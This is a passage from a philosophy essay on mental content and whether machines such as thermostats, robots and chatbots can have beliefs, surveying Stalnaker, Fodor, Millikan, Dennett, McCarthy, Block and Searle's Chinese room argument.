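Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) keeps the link between content and correlation, but bases content on what a state would indicate under optimal conditions. Tang's *Intentionality and Partial Belief* explains the idea with Stalnaker's example of tree rings. Under optimal conditions, a tree has ten rings only if it is ten years old, and because it is. A tree that grew an extra ring in an unusual year therefore misrepresents its age.

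Trees don't have beliefs either, so Stalnaker adds a condition about action. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, states the whole theory in two clauses. A person believes that p if and only if:

- she is in some state that, under optimal conditions, she would be in because p is the case, or because of something that entails p
- she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires in a world where p and her other beliefs are true

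For Stalnaker, someone desires that p if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about that p if her beliefs were true. Belief and desire thus depend on each other, as they did for the behaviourists, but the causal condition gives beliefs their content without mentioning desires.

On this theory the skylight robot can be wrong. If optimal conditions exclude hoses, x = 1 indicates rain even when the neighbour sprays the sensor. The action condition is harder for the robot to meet. Stalnaker describes belief and desire as states of a potentially rational agent, and a robot with one response to one input gives us little reason to say that it wants dry paintings rather than a closed skylight. We would have more reason to say so if the robot could also fetch a tarpaulin, or move the paintings when the skylight jammed.

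Neither condition mentions brains or speech. In *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, Stalnaker (1990) imagines Martians who hatch long after their parents have died and never meet another of their kind. They observe, calculate and experiment but have no use for communication. He finds such creatures easy to imagine and uses them to argue against the view that only speakers can have beliefs. Never speaking would not prevent a sophisticated robot from having beliefs either.

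It is much less clear what makes conditions optimal. We can't define them as the conditions in which a person's beliefs are true, because we would need to know what she believes before we could apply that definition. Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, quotes Barry Loewer's demand that such a theory specify its conditions without using semantic or intentional notions. This is difficult even for ordinary cases. As Speaks notes, optimal conditions must exclude illusions, but it is natural to define an illusion as an experience that misrepresents the world.

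Stalnaker replies that misrepresentation is a deviation from a norm. We presume that people's beliefs match their surroundings, and when a belief doesn't, we expect to find something unusual in the environment, such as misleading evidence, or in the person, such as wishful thinking. He thinks exactly which conditions are normal is an empirical question, which we answer while explaining what a creature can and can't do.

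Appealing to normal conditions is reasonable for a species that biologists can study. But at a museum in a desert, where it rains twice a year and the neighbour waters his roof garden every day, the hose is statistically normal, and when x = 1 the hose is almost always the cause. The engineer may have installed the sensor to detect rain, but if her purpose makes x = 1 about rain, then its intentionality is derived from hers. A defender of original intentionality in machines needs a standard of normality that comes from neither the statistics nor the engineer.

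Speaks adds what he calls the conjunction problem. Under optimal conditions, Ava believes that it is raining both because it is raining and because conditions are optimal. If she had been drugged or confused, the rain might not have had this effect. Her state therefore indicates that it is raining *and* that conditions are optimal. Stalnaker's theory then implies that anyone who believes anything also believes that she is in optimal conditions, which is plainly false of people who think that some of their beliefs are mistaken. A defender could stipulate that the conditions are never part of the content, but he needs a better reason than that the theory otherwise gives the wrong answer.

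Tang's objection concerns degrees of belief. Someone might be 70 per cent confident that a radioactive atom will decay within the hour. Even under the best conditions, the decay itself does not make her 70 per cent confident. The atom's objective probability of decaying is a more plausible cause, but Tang argues that rewriting the theory in terms of objective probabilities doesn't work either. The objection matters for machines because many of them assign probabilities and never simply accept or reject anything.

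### Sentences in the head

Stalnaker's theory also has trouble with Ava's two names for Venus. If believing is a kind of indicating, her belief that Hesperus is shining and a belief that Phosphorus is shining would indicate the same fact. Stanley explains that Stalnaker accepts this as a consequence of the best naturalistic account of intentionality and looks for other explanations of why the two beliefs seem different. For instance, someone who hears "Hesperus is Phosphorus" may learn something about what the names refer to.

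Hartry Field and Jerry Fodor account for the difference by positing sentences in the believer's head. In "Mental Representation" (1978), Field proposed to divide the explanation of belief into two parts. A person believes that p if and only if her inner system of representation contains a sentence S that she stores as a belief and that means that p. Whether she stores S as a belief depends on S's causal role, which a psychologist could describe without knowing what S means.

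Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s how the truth of a complex sentence depends on what its simple names and predicates apply to. If his method also works for inner sentences, a theory of meaning for them need only explain how the simplest inner symbols refer to things. Field expected the explanation to be causal. Ava would then have two inner symbols, both causally connected to Venus.

Fodor called the inner system a language of thought. Kaye objects that the theory implies infants and animals have an inner language much like ours, since we ascribe beliefs to them too.

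Stalnaker has a different objection. Suppose Angus believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London. He says so when asked, and he plans his trips accordingly. If psychologists discovered that he stores this information as a mental map and has no inner sentence with that structure, we would not conclude that he lacked the belief. This is a strong argument against the claim that belief reports describe the form in which people store information. It is weaker against Fodor's psychology, because Stalnaker grants that we may store some information as sentences and that there could be good evidence for this.

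In "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978), Fodor argued that a computer's program doesn't by itself give its symbols their meanings. He was attacking "procedural semantics", a view that several AI researchers and psychologists defended in the 1970s, on which understanding a sentence consists in translating it into a procedure that the machine can carry out. When a computer compiles a question about the weather, it translates the question into machine code, and machine code is naturally interpreted as referring to the machine itself. For example, an instruction may copy the number at one memory address to another. Translating "Is it raining?" into such instructions doesn't explain how any of the symbols came to be about rain.

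A procedural semanticist could reply that some procedures use sensors. The procedure for "It is raining" might be to check whether the roof is wet. Fodor thought this amounted to verificationism, the old doctrine that the meaning of a sentence is the method of checking it. Verificationism is the "grandmother" of his title. But a hose can also wet the roof, so "rain" doesn't mean "whatever passes the test".

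Fodor was one of the main advocates of computational psychology, and he was not attacking it when he argued that a program determines how a machine processes its symbols, while something else determines what they refer to. His theory therefore does not rule out that a machine's symbols can refer to things. If museum staff type "rain" into a weather database every morning, the database is connected to rain only through the staff. The theory gives us no reason to say the same of a robot whose symbols respond to rain directly, provided that we can say which causal connections determine reference.

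### The disjunction problem

Suppose the skylight robot acquires a symbol, RAIN. Rain causes the robot to store it, and sometimes the hose does too. On the simplest causal theory, a symbol means whatever causes it, so RAIN means "rain or hose" and the robot is right in both cases. Fodor named this the disjunction problem. Anything we would say caused a mistake becomes part of the symbol's meaning, so on this theory the robot can't be mistaken when it stores the symbol.

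The problem is acute for Fred Dretske because he set a high standard for information. Brandl, in *Intentionality, Information, and Experience*, quotes the definition from Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. A signal carries the information that something is F only if the probability of its being F, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is exactly 1, so a signal that occasionally occurs without rain does not carry the information that it is raining.

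Dretske's solution was to let a learning period fix a symbol's content. While a child is learning a word, her teachers correct her until she applies it only to the right things. The symbol comes to mean what it carried information about during this period, so later uses in other circumstances can be false. Engineers would likewise adjust the robot until only rain produced RAIN, then send it to the museum. Fodor objected that no sharp line separates learning a word from using it. Even if one did, he argued, we would have to consider what *would* have happened during training in other circumstances. If a hose would have produced RAIN had anyone turned one on, then RAIN carried only the information that there was rain or a hose, even in training.

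The objection that no clear line separates learning from later use has less force for machines than for children, because engineers often do stop adjusting a system on a particular day. The objection about untested cases applies equally to both, because a finite training period always leaves out some situations in which the system would respond in the same way. If those situations help determine what a state represents, its content is disjunctive again.

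Fodor's own solution, which he developed in the late 1980s, is that mistaken uses of a symbol depend on correct ones but not the other way round. A horse on a dark night can make someone think "cow", but only because cows make her think "cow". If cows lost this effect, horses would lose it too, but cows could keep it even if horses lost it. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. On his theory, "cow" means cow because the symbol's causal connections to other things depend asymmetrically on its connection to cows.

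The one-sensor robot does badly on this test. Rain and the hose both produce RAIN by wetting the sensor, and if a cover kept rain off the sensor, a damp cloth under it would still produce the symbol. The connection with rain depends on the connection with wetness, and not the other way round, so RAIN means something like "wet sensor". Fodor could accept this. He thought creatures like us escape the difficulty because a cow can affect us by countless routes that share no single pattern of stimulation. A robot that could detect rain by sight, sound and touch, and from weather reports, might escape it in the same way.

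The main difficulty is to explain why horses cause "cow" thoughts only because cows do. The obvious explanation is that the thinker mistakes the horse for a cow, but this assumes that her thought is already about cows. Fodor replied that his theory requires only that this dependence exist, and that one can state it without mentioning meaning. This keeps the definition from being circular, but leaves us no independent way to tell which connections depend on which. In unclear cases, people are likely to rely on their opinions about what the symbol means.

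Ruth Millikan's theory replaces these comparisons with history. As Tang explains it, we look at the system that uses a representation (its "consumer") and ask what conditions explain the consumer's past successes. A frog's visual system produces a certain signal when a small dark object passes, and the frog snaps. Snapping has fed frogs when the object was a fly, which is part of why frogs still exist. The signal therefore represents a fly, and when a speck of dust sets it off, the frog misrepresents its surroundings. Millikan stresses that her "normal" conditions need not be common, so the signal could represent a fly even if most snaps caught nothing.

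Millikan's theory supplies the standard of normality that the desert museum lacked, but it may not select the content we expected. Suppose museums have kept this type of robot in service because closing the skylight has saved paintings. Closing it protects them from both rain and a hose, so the condition that explains the robot's success is that water is about to come in. The robot is therefore right when it responds to a hose and wrong when it responds to dew on the sensor. Critics have made the same complaint about the frog. In the ponds where frogs evolved, flies, food and small dark objects were nearly always the same things, so it is doubtful that natural selection determines which of them the frog's signal represents. Millikan can answer that only the presence of food explains why snapping kept frogs alive, but then the signal is about food, whereas many biologists would say it is about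 prey or movement.

Speaks points out that people often form new beliefs, many of which occur only once and so have no history of success. Millikan answers that selection can favour a whole system of rules. A honeybee's dance may indicate a place that no bee has ever danced about, because the rule relating dances to places has a history. Her theory also implies that a creature with no history has no beliefs. Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of him. On Millikan's view this "Swampman" has no thoughts, however sensibly he talks. She accepts this result, but many other philosophers think it refutes her theory.

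Unlike Swampman, an artificial system has a history of design and often of training. If its states have their functions only because a designer wanted them to, their content looks derived. If training preserved an internal state because of what that state did, the case is closer to the frog's. However, training a neural network usually adjusts a single system rather than selecting among many that reproduce, and it is an open question whether this matters to the theory.

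Success semantics explains what a belief is about without appealing to the believer's history. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that what a chicken believes about a caterpillar depends on the conditions under which the chicken's behaviour would be useful. J. T. Whyte developed this suggestion into a theory in the 1990s. According to *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017), the basic idea is that a state is a belief that p if it tends to combine with the agent's desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if p were true. Swampman can meet this condition even though he has no history.

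One problem is that a true belief doesn't guarantee success. The robot may be right that it is raining and still ruin the paintings because it is wrong about which switch closes the skylight. Shojaeenejad adopts Bence Nanay's suggestion that a true belief need only make success more probable, whether or not the agent's other representations are accurate. The theory also explains the content of beliefs by appeal to desires, so it would be circular if it explained the content of desires by appeal to beliefs.

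Whyte tried to break the circle with a class of basic desires. On his account, a basic desire is for whatever makes it go away and reinforces the behaviour that led to that result. Shojaeenejad's counterexample is a desire for chocolate. Fake chocolate with the right taste, smell and crunch would remove the desire and reinforce the behaviour just as well, so Whyte's test doesn't show that the desire was for chocolate. Shojaeenejad concludes that the theory should start with desires for experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste, and build up to desires for things in the world.

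That repair may exclude some machines. If desires for experiences are the only possible starting point, a system without experiences has no beliefs or desires, however well it behaves. Whyte's original version could include systems trained by reinforcement, in which engineers strengthen whatever behaviour precedes a reward signal, because such systems could have states that work roughly like his basic desires. But the signal plays the same role for these systems as the taste of chocolate does for the eater. A robot rewarded whenever a sensor beside the paintings reads "dry" would learn just as readily from a broken sensor, so Whyte's test gives us no reason to say that it wants dry paintings rather than a dry reading.

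## Is being interpretable as a believer enough to be one?

Stalnaker, Fodor and Millikan each look for a fact about a state's causes or history that gives the state its content. Daniel Dennett starts instead from how people predict one another. They assume that others have sensible beliefs and desires, and this works far better than any prediction they could make from physics. On his mature view, known as interpretationism, anything whose behaviour we can predict in this way, reliably and in detail, has beliefs.

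### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move. She could take the "physical stance" and trace the electrical energy through the circuits, which would work in principle but be far too slow. She could take the "design stance" and follow the program step by step, assuming no part breaks down. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to do this. Her best hope is the "intentional stance". She assumes the computer is well designed for winning, works out what information it has about the position, and predicts it will make the most reasonable move.

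This method is riskier than the others because it fails if the program plays badly as well as if the hardware breaks. It also rarely picks out a single move, but it can reduce a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He claimed only that this method is useful, and added that the definition "does not say that Intentional systems really have beliefs and desires". A player who speaks of the computer's "information-store" will make the same predictions as one who speaks of its beliefs.

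Dennett also did not think that the intentional stance explained intelligence. A scientist who describes one part of the brain as sending a message to another is assuming a reader who understands the message. Dennett called this taking out a loan of intelligence. To explain intelligence, the scientist has to replace that reader with a mechanism that does the same job without understanding anything.

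### Belief as an objective pattern

Dennett (1981) claims in *True Believers* that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. On his account, for the system to believe that p is for its most predictive interpretation to include that belief.

To interpret a system as a believer, we assume that it believes the truths that matter to its interests and that it could have learned from experience. We also assume that it has the desires it ought to have, which for people include desires for food, comfort and survival. Then we predict that it will act rationally given those beliefs and desires. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves many true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on a barstool correctly believes that he is in a bar and that the stool is about a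 yard away.

An obvious objection is that counting anything interpretable as a believer makes everything a believer. We could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, and then correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replies that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit, so the interpretation gave us no new predictive power.

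But predictive power seems to depend on who is predicting. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians whose physics is good enough to predict everything people do, particle by particle. They would not need the intentional stance, so it may seem that humans are believers only from the point of view of less clever observers.

Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something objective. Suppose they predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who did not know this would have overlooked a real pattern. He concludes that the success of the intentional stance is a matter of fact, even though we choose whether to adopt it.

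This is a good argument that the pattern is real, but it doesn't show that there is nothing more to having beliefs. Fodor could agree about the pattern and say that beliefs are the inner sentences that cause it. Dennett himself expects some version of the inner-language hypothesis to turn out true, but he objects to treating it as obvious or as part of what it means to have a belief.

He also answers the problem of the punched cards that Carter and Spassky read differently. A simple thermostat raises the same problem. If we connected it to different equipment, it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are about a boiler only because it is attached to one. We could then give it a camera that recognises shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to use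 the device for anything except heating a room, or to interpret its states as about anything else. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, though others always remain possible in principle.

Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person might occasionally be about equally good and better than any others. In that case, he thinks there is no further fact about which one is right. He considers this possibility negligible in practice for systems as complex as human beings.

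### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, came to a similar view from engineering. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) separates legitimacy from usefulness, which Dennett's early paper conflates. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

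Ascribing beliefs to a program can be useful even to someone who has its complete listing, because she usually cannot observe its current state, and a full simulation may be a billion times too slow. One of his examples is a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. If a user complains that the system will not run his program, perhaps it believes that he has just had a turn or has used up his quota. An engineer can often test these guesses without knowing much about how the system works inside.

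Ascribing beliefs to thermostats has hardly any such benefit, because anyone can understand the mechanism. McCarthy still thinks the ascription is legitimate, and says he insists on it partly as a provocation. His thermostat can have three beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and it has the goal that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on. It also does not understand the concept "too cold", and needs nothing corresponding to the structure of our sentence "The room is too cold".

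McCarthy's main contribution is a method for criticising ascriptions. Let B(s, p) mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For a particular machine we could simply write down a rule that says which beliefs go with which states. McCarthy doubted that anyone could write one such rule for all machines, so he proposed a "second-order" definition, which is a test for whether a proposed B is a good one for a given machine in a given world. His criteria include the following:

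- The beliefs should include sufficiently obvious consequences of other beliefs.
- They should change in reasonable ways, through observation, communication or inference.
- They should be as consistent as possible.
- The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If the machine makes assertions, it should believe them, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying.
- Other things being equal, an interpretation with fewer beliefs is better.

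The last criterion rules out beliefs for stones, since we can explain everything a stone does without them. The first is much weaker than logical omniscience because it covers only the obvious consequences of a machine's beliefs. On this account, a machine believes p if p is among its beliefs under every reasonably good B.

McCarthy compares the method to solving a cryptogram. We rarely prove that a solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the text is very short. The comparison is less reassuring about thermostats than about people, because a thermostat does so little that different interpretations could fit its behavior. McCarthy mentions an alternative interpretation in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he is not sure which interpretation is better.

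McCarthy also thought that Dennett had ascribed too much belief to chess computers. The programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. For example, they could not represent the thought that Black has a weak pawn and that White might cramp Black's position by attacking it. Anyone who ascribed this belief to a program because it would be rational to hold would make bad predictions, and McCarthy thought the absence of the belief explained many of the programs' weaknesses.

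### A mathematical version

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, turn the idea into mathematics. They ask when an observer can consistently treat a system *as if* it were an agent, and take no position on whether "true" agents must meet further conditions. Their framework has these parts:

- The system has a finite set S of possible sensor values and a finite set A of possible actions.
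- A policy π gives the probability of each action at the next step, after any history of sensor values and actions. It describes everything the system would do, including in situations that never arise.
- A "teleo-environment" ε gives the probability of each sensor value at the next step, along with a signal for success or lack of success. The system cannot observe this signal.
- ε is a permissible attribution for π if and only if no other policy has a higher probability of achieving success at least once in ε.

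A teleo-environment represents a system's beliefs and goal together. It describes the world the observer interprets the system as believing in, which may be nothing like the system's real surroundings, and defines what the system is trying to achieve there.

A small example shows how the two can trade off. At the first step, a system has a 0.9 chance of succeeding and entering environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y, which its sensors cannot distinguish from X. At the second step, the system succeeds if it takes action A in X or action B in Y.

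The system should choose B, even though it is probably in X. If it is in X, it has already succeeded once, and a second success adds nothing. Choosing A therefore leaves its chance of at least one success at 0.9, while choosing B raises it to 1.

Suppose we see the system choose B. We could say that it is certain it is in Y and wants to succeed there, or that it is 90 per cent confident it is in X but no longer cares what happens in X. Both attributions are permissible and fit exactly the same behaviour. The first comes from a rule that McGregor and colleagues call "value-laden filtering", under which the system updates its beliefs as though it had learned that it has not yet succeeded. The second comes from ordinary Bayesian updating, after we redefine the goal so that success can occur only once.

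They prove that if an attribution is permissible now, the version updated by value-laden filtering will be permissible at the next step. An observer can therefore give a consistent account of how the system's beliefs change over time, though other accounts will usually fit too.

Another of their theorems is more troubling for anyone who hoped to identify believers by their behaviour. For every deterministic policy, there is a teleo-environment in which that policy is the only optimal one. We can construct it by imagining a world in which the system can no longer succeed once it does anything other than what it actually does. Dennett's lectern example raises the same problem. Policies that involve chance can also be optimal, but they can be uniquely optimal only if the system has some limitation, such as a poor memory. If we ascribe a goal that the system will achieve whatever it does, every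 policy is optimal.

The absent-minded driver, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows why limitations matter. A driver needs to take the second exit from a motorway, but at each exit he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. In the simplest version, his best policy is to turn off with probability one half at each exit, which gives him a one in four chance of taking the second. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), treats a version of this case. The driver's policy is the best available to someone without a memory, but no attribution that updates by value-laden filtering fits it.

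McGregor and colleagues regard rival attributions as a strength, since these reflect the observer's freedom in how to apply the stance. They also acknowledge that their framework provides no way to determine which permissible attribution is better or more natural. It also cannot distinguish the belief that there are seven biscuits in a jar from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, so it fails the test of fine-grained content for much the same reason that Hintikka's model does.

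Dennett's later work suggests how to rank the rivals. In "Real Patterns" (1991) he held that data contain a pattern if they can be described more efficiently than by listing them bit by bit. The contrived goal that fits every deterministic machine does badly by this standard, because stating the goal requires writing out everything the machine would do. A good interpretation of a person is far shorter than a record of her movements. The theorem is thus compatible with Dennett's theory, but it shows that the theory must rely mostly on efficiency, because fit with rational behaviour is too easy to achieve.

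### People who reason badly

The intentional stance assumes rationality, but people are often irrational. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, Stich (2011, reprint) argues that Dennett's notion of belief leaves us unable to describe ordinary mistakes. An ideally rational system, like the agent in Hintikka's model, is logically omniscient, so it never makes an error in reasoning. But when a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change, she assumes that he is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is a cheat.

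Excuses depend on such descriptions. Stich imagines Oscar, a safety engineer who fails to halt an operation that causes an explosion. Oscar's data entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of danger, but nobody could have derived it at the time, because the derivation depends on a theorem proved six months later. Oscar is not to blame, because he did not believe the equation held. If he had believed everything his data entailed, he would have had no excuse.

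Dennett recommends starting from perfect rationality and "revising downward" as the evidence requires, so he does not claim that people are ideally rational. The interpreter only needs the person to be rational enough to reach the conclusions that matter in the situation. Dennett adds that in some cases of irrationality, such as self-deception, there is no fact about exactly what the person believes. He could say the same about what the boy believes about the sum when he makes his mistake.

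Revising downward deals with Oscar, but then we have to decide how far to revise. Stich contrasts Oscar with Otto, who has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. The light flashes, and Otto does nothing. He later says that he remembered the instruction and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. Nobody would accept this, and we would look for a hidden motive or conclude that he wasn't paying attention. According to Stich, the difference is that we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's.

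If this is right, we interpret people by their similarity to ourselves more than by an ideal of reason. Similarity is a poor guide to interpreting machines. A program may prove a difficult theorem and then fail at something any competent adult would get right. An interpreter who relies on similarity will not know whether to treat the failure as a slip or as evidence that the program had no beliefs on the subject.

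Dennett also argued that natural selection makes it safe to assume that creatures are rational, since those with false beliefs tend to die. Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to avoid everything that looks similar, even if most of it is harmless. The same applies to trained machines, because training strengthens whatever earns a reward, which can include comforting falsehoods if human raters prefer them.

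### Block's machine

Stich's cases involve people who clearly have beliefs but do not fit the ideal. Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) describes the opposite case, a machine whose conversation fits the ideal perfectly but which seems to have no intelligence.

Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour, all written out beforehand by a large team of programmers. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on for the full hour. The intentional stance would work as well on this machine as on a person, because everything it prints is what a sensible person might have said. But the machine only looks up stored lines, so Block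 concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal process that produces it.

Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had only a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, and took thirty turns, the machine would need replies for 10⁹⁰ different conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Dennett thinks this kind of fact is important. He argues in *True Believers* that small increases in what a system can do tend to cause enormous increases in its complexity, so brains must represent things in some compact and flexible way. Any real system that can hold a conversation as well as a person must have solved the same problem. So if the intentional stance works on a real system, this is strong evidence that the system has a suitable internal structure.

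Block can accept all of this, because his claim was about what intelligence *is*. An impossible machine can be a counterexample to a definition even if it could never mislead us in practice. Dennett wrote that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is "all there is" to being a true believer, and the machine seems to qualify under that definition. A defender of the definition can either accept that the machine has beliefs or add a condition about internal organisation. McClamrock's cognitivist adds such a condition by requiring that a system run the same program in the strong sense.

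Adding such a condition seems to me the better choice, since the only reason to accept that the table has beliefs is to save the definition. The considerable drawback is that the theory then needs an account of which kinds of internal process count, and interpretationism was attractive partly because it did not need one. McCarthy's criteria mention internal states, but they do not obviously help. We could ascribe beliefs to each position in Block's table, and those beliefs would change in reasonable ways, because the programmers stored only reasonable conversations.

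Language models do not work like Block's machine. They answer questions that nobody has asked before, and they could not store a reply to every conversation. This removes one reason for denying that they have beliefs, but it doesn't show that their internal processes are of the right kind.

### Are thermostats and chatbots believers?

Many people think a theory must be mistaken if it implies that a thermostat has beliefs. Dennett replies that belief comes in degrees. He sees "no magic moment" between the thermostat and a system that really represents the world, only a long series of devices with increasingly rich connections to their surroundings.

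In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter rule, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many different ways and in response to many different stimuli. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, so saying that the animal "wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" unites facts that would otherwise look unrelated. A thermostat closes its switch by the same simple mechanism every time, so we gain nothing by adding that it thought the room was cold. The condition gives a principled reason to exclude thermostats, using the same idea that Dennett used against the Martians. It does not exclude complex machines, since a robot that kept paintings dry in a dozen different ways could satisfy it as well as an animal does.

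Searle's complaint is more basic, since he would count all such ascriptions as observer-relative, however complex the machine.

Eric Schwitzgebel also treats belief as a pattern, but one that we can identify without asking whether it is useful for prediction. In "A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief" (2002), he argues that to believe something is to have roughly the dispositions that we associate with believing it. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so if asked, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and feel surprised if she finds none. A person can have some of the dispositions that go with a belief and lack others. A professor may sincerely argue that all races are equally intelligent and yet be surprised whenever a black student makes a clever remark. For Schwitzgebel, it is not quite right to say either that she believes the races are equally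 intelligent or that she doesn't.

This account avoids Stich's objection because it does not require people to be rational. On this account, a chatbot may have many of the dispositions to speak and draw conclusions that are part of believing something. But the pattern also includes feeling surprised, which is a conscious experience, so chatbots match only part of it if they have no experiences. Schwitzgebel's term "belief*" would cover that part.

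In "Going Whole Hog" (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think we should start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from a theory of belief. They then appeal to connections between mental capacities, arguing that a system that answers a question correctly often knows the answer, and that whatever knows something also believes it. They conclude that advanced language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, but leave consciousness aside. They don't think hallucinations, in which a model confidently states something false, refute this, since people also make things up.

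The argument depends heavily on its starting point, that language models answer questions. A talking clock "answers" when someone presses a button to ask the time, but few people would say that it knows the time. Cappelen and Dever defend the literal reading of "answers" for language models, and the comparison with a clock is rather unfair because a model can handle a great variety of questions. Still, anyone who doubts that the model has beliefs will probably also doubt that it answers questions in the sense that requires knowledge.

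Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street defend a more cautious position in "Deflating Deflationism" (2025). They examine two ways of arguing that language models have no mental states. One is to show that a model's apparent abilities break down when the task changes slightly. The other is to explain its behaviour by its origins, for example by saying that it produces a sentence because similar sentences were common in its training data. They find both powerful but not decisive. They think ordinary practice gives us a defeasible reason to ascribe beliefs, desires and knowledge to language models, as long as we understand these states in an undemanding way. They advise much more caution about consciousness.

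This is a reasonable position, though a critic can object that it holds only because it uses an undemanding sense of "belief". The objection has some force, but ascribing a belief in this sense still has content because, on Dennett's account, it commits us to predictions about what the system will do in other situations, and those predictions can fail.

Chatbots provide many opportunities for this. A chatbot asked to play someone who thinks the Earth is flat will argue fluently for that view, and in a different conversation it will say that the Earth is round. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we think of such systems as playing roles. Under McCarthy's criteria, we would have to ascribe to the chatbot a goal that explains why it asserts what it does not believe, such as playing the part the user requested. That is a good explanation if the chatbot's other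 answers, and its actions with any tools it can use, are consistent once we set the role-play aside. If they vary just as much with every change of wording, no single set of beliefs will predict them well, and by Dennett's criterion there will be no fact about what the chatbot believes on the subject.

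## Does running the right program suffice for understanding? Searle's objection

A natural response to Block's machine is that a system has beliefs if it reaches its answers by running the same program as someone who has them. John Searle argued that no program is enough, however closely it follows the steps of human thought.

### The man in the room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader will say he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a "script", a stored representation of what usually happens in restaurants.

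In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) considered the claims that a machine running such a program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand stories. He called the view behind these claims "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", which uses computers as tools for testing hypotheses about the mind.

Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching characters across the batches by their shapes and for handing certain characters back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules the program and the characters he hands back answers. Eventually he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his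 answers from those of a native speaker.

The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Both sets of answers look equally good from the outside. But he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese ones, although he has done everything a computer running the program would do. Searle concludes that a computer running the program would not understand the stories either. He is more cautious about whether the program explains human understanding. He admits he has not proved that people don't manipulate formal symbols when they read a story, but he thinks nobody has given any reason to believe that they do.

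Before Searle, others had imagined humans carrying out programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions Alan Turing's "paper machine" of 1948, a set of written instructions for playing chess that someone could follow without knowing the game. In Anatoly Dneprov's story "The Game" (1961), 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence. In Searle's example, one person answers questions in both English and Chinese, and so can compare the two experiences.

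### What Searle denies

In 1984 Searle restated his argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax alone neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. So programs alone neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

A process is formal in this sense if it responds to the shapes of symbols, not their meanings, like the clerk's rule for deriving "A" from "A and B". The third premise is the controversial one, and the room is Searle's main evidence for it. He also appeals to how symbols get their meanings in logic. A logician who invents a formal language lists its symbols and the rules for rearranging them, but must supply an interpretation separately. The same rules allow many interpretations, just as the same punched cards could be about missiles or chess.

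Searle denies only that running a certain program could be enough by itself for understanding. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards human brains as machines that do. He also allows that we could build a thinking machine if we duplicated the relevant causes, perhaps with a different chemistry. For him, whether Martians with different brains could have beliefs is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could occur without chlorophyll. He even grants that a digital computer can think, if the term covers anything that can be described as running a program, because brains can be described as running any number of programs and people think. His argument therefore leaves open whether a particular computer might understand something because of a property other than the program it runs.

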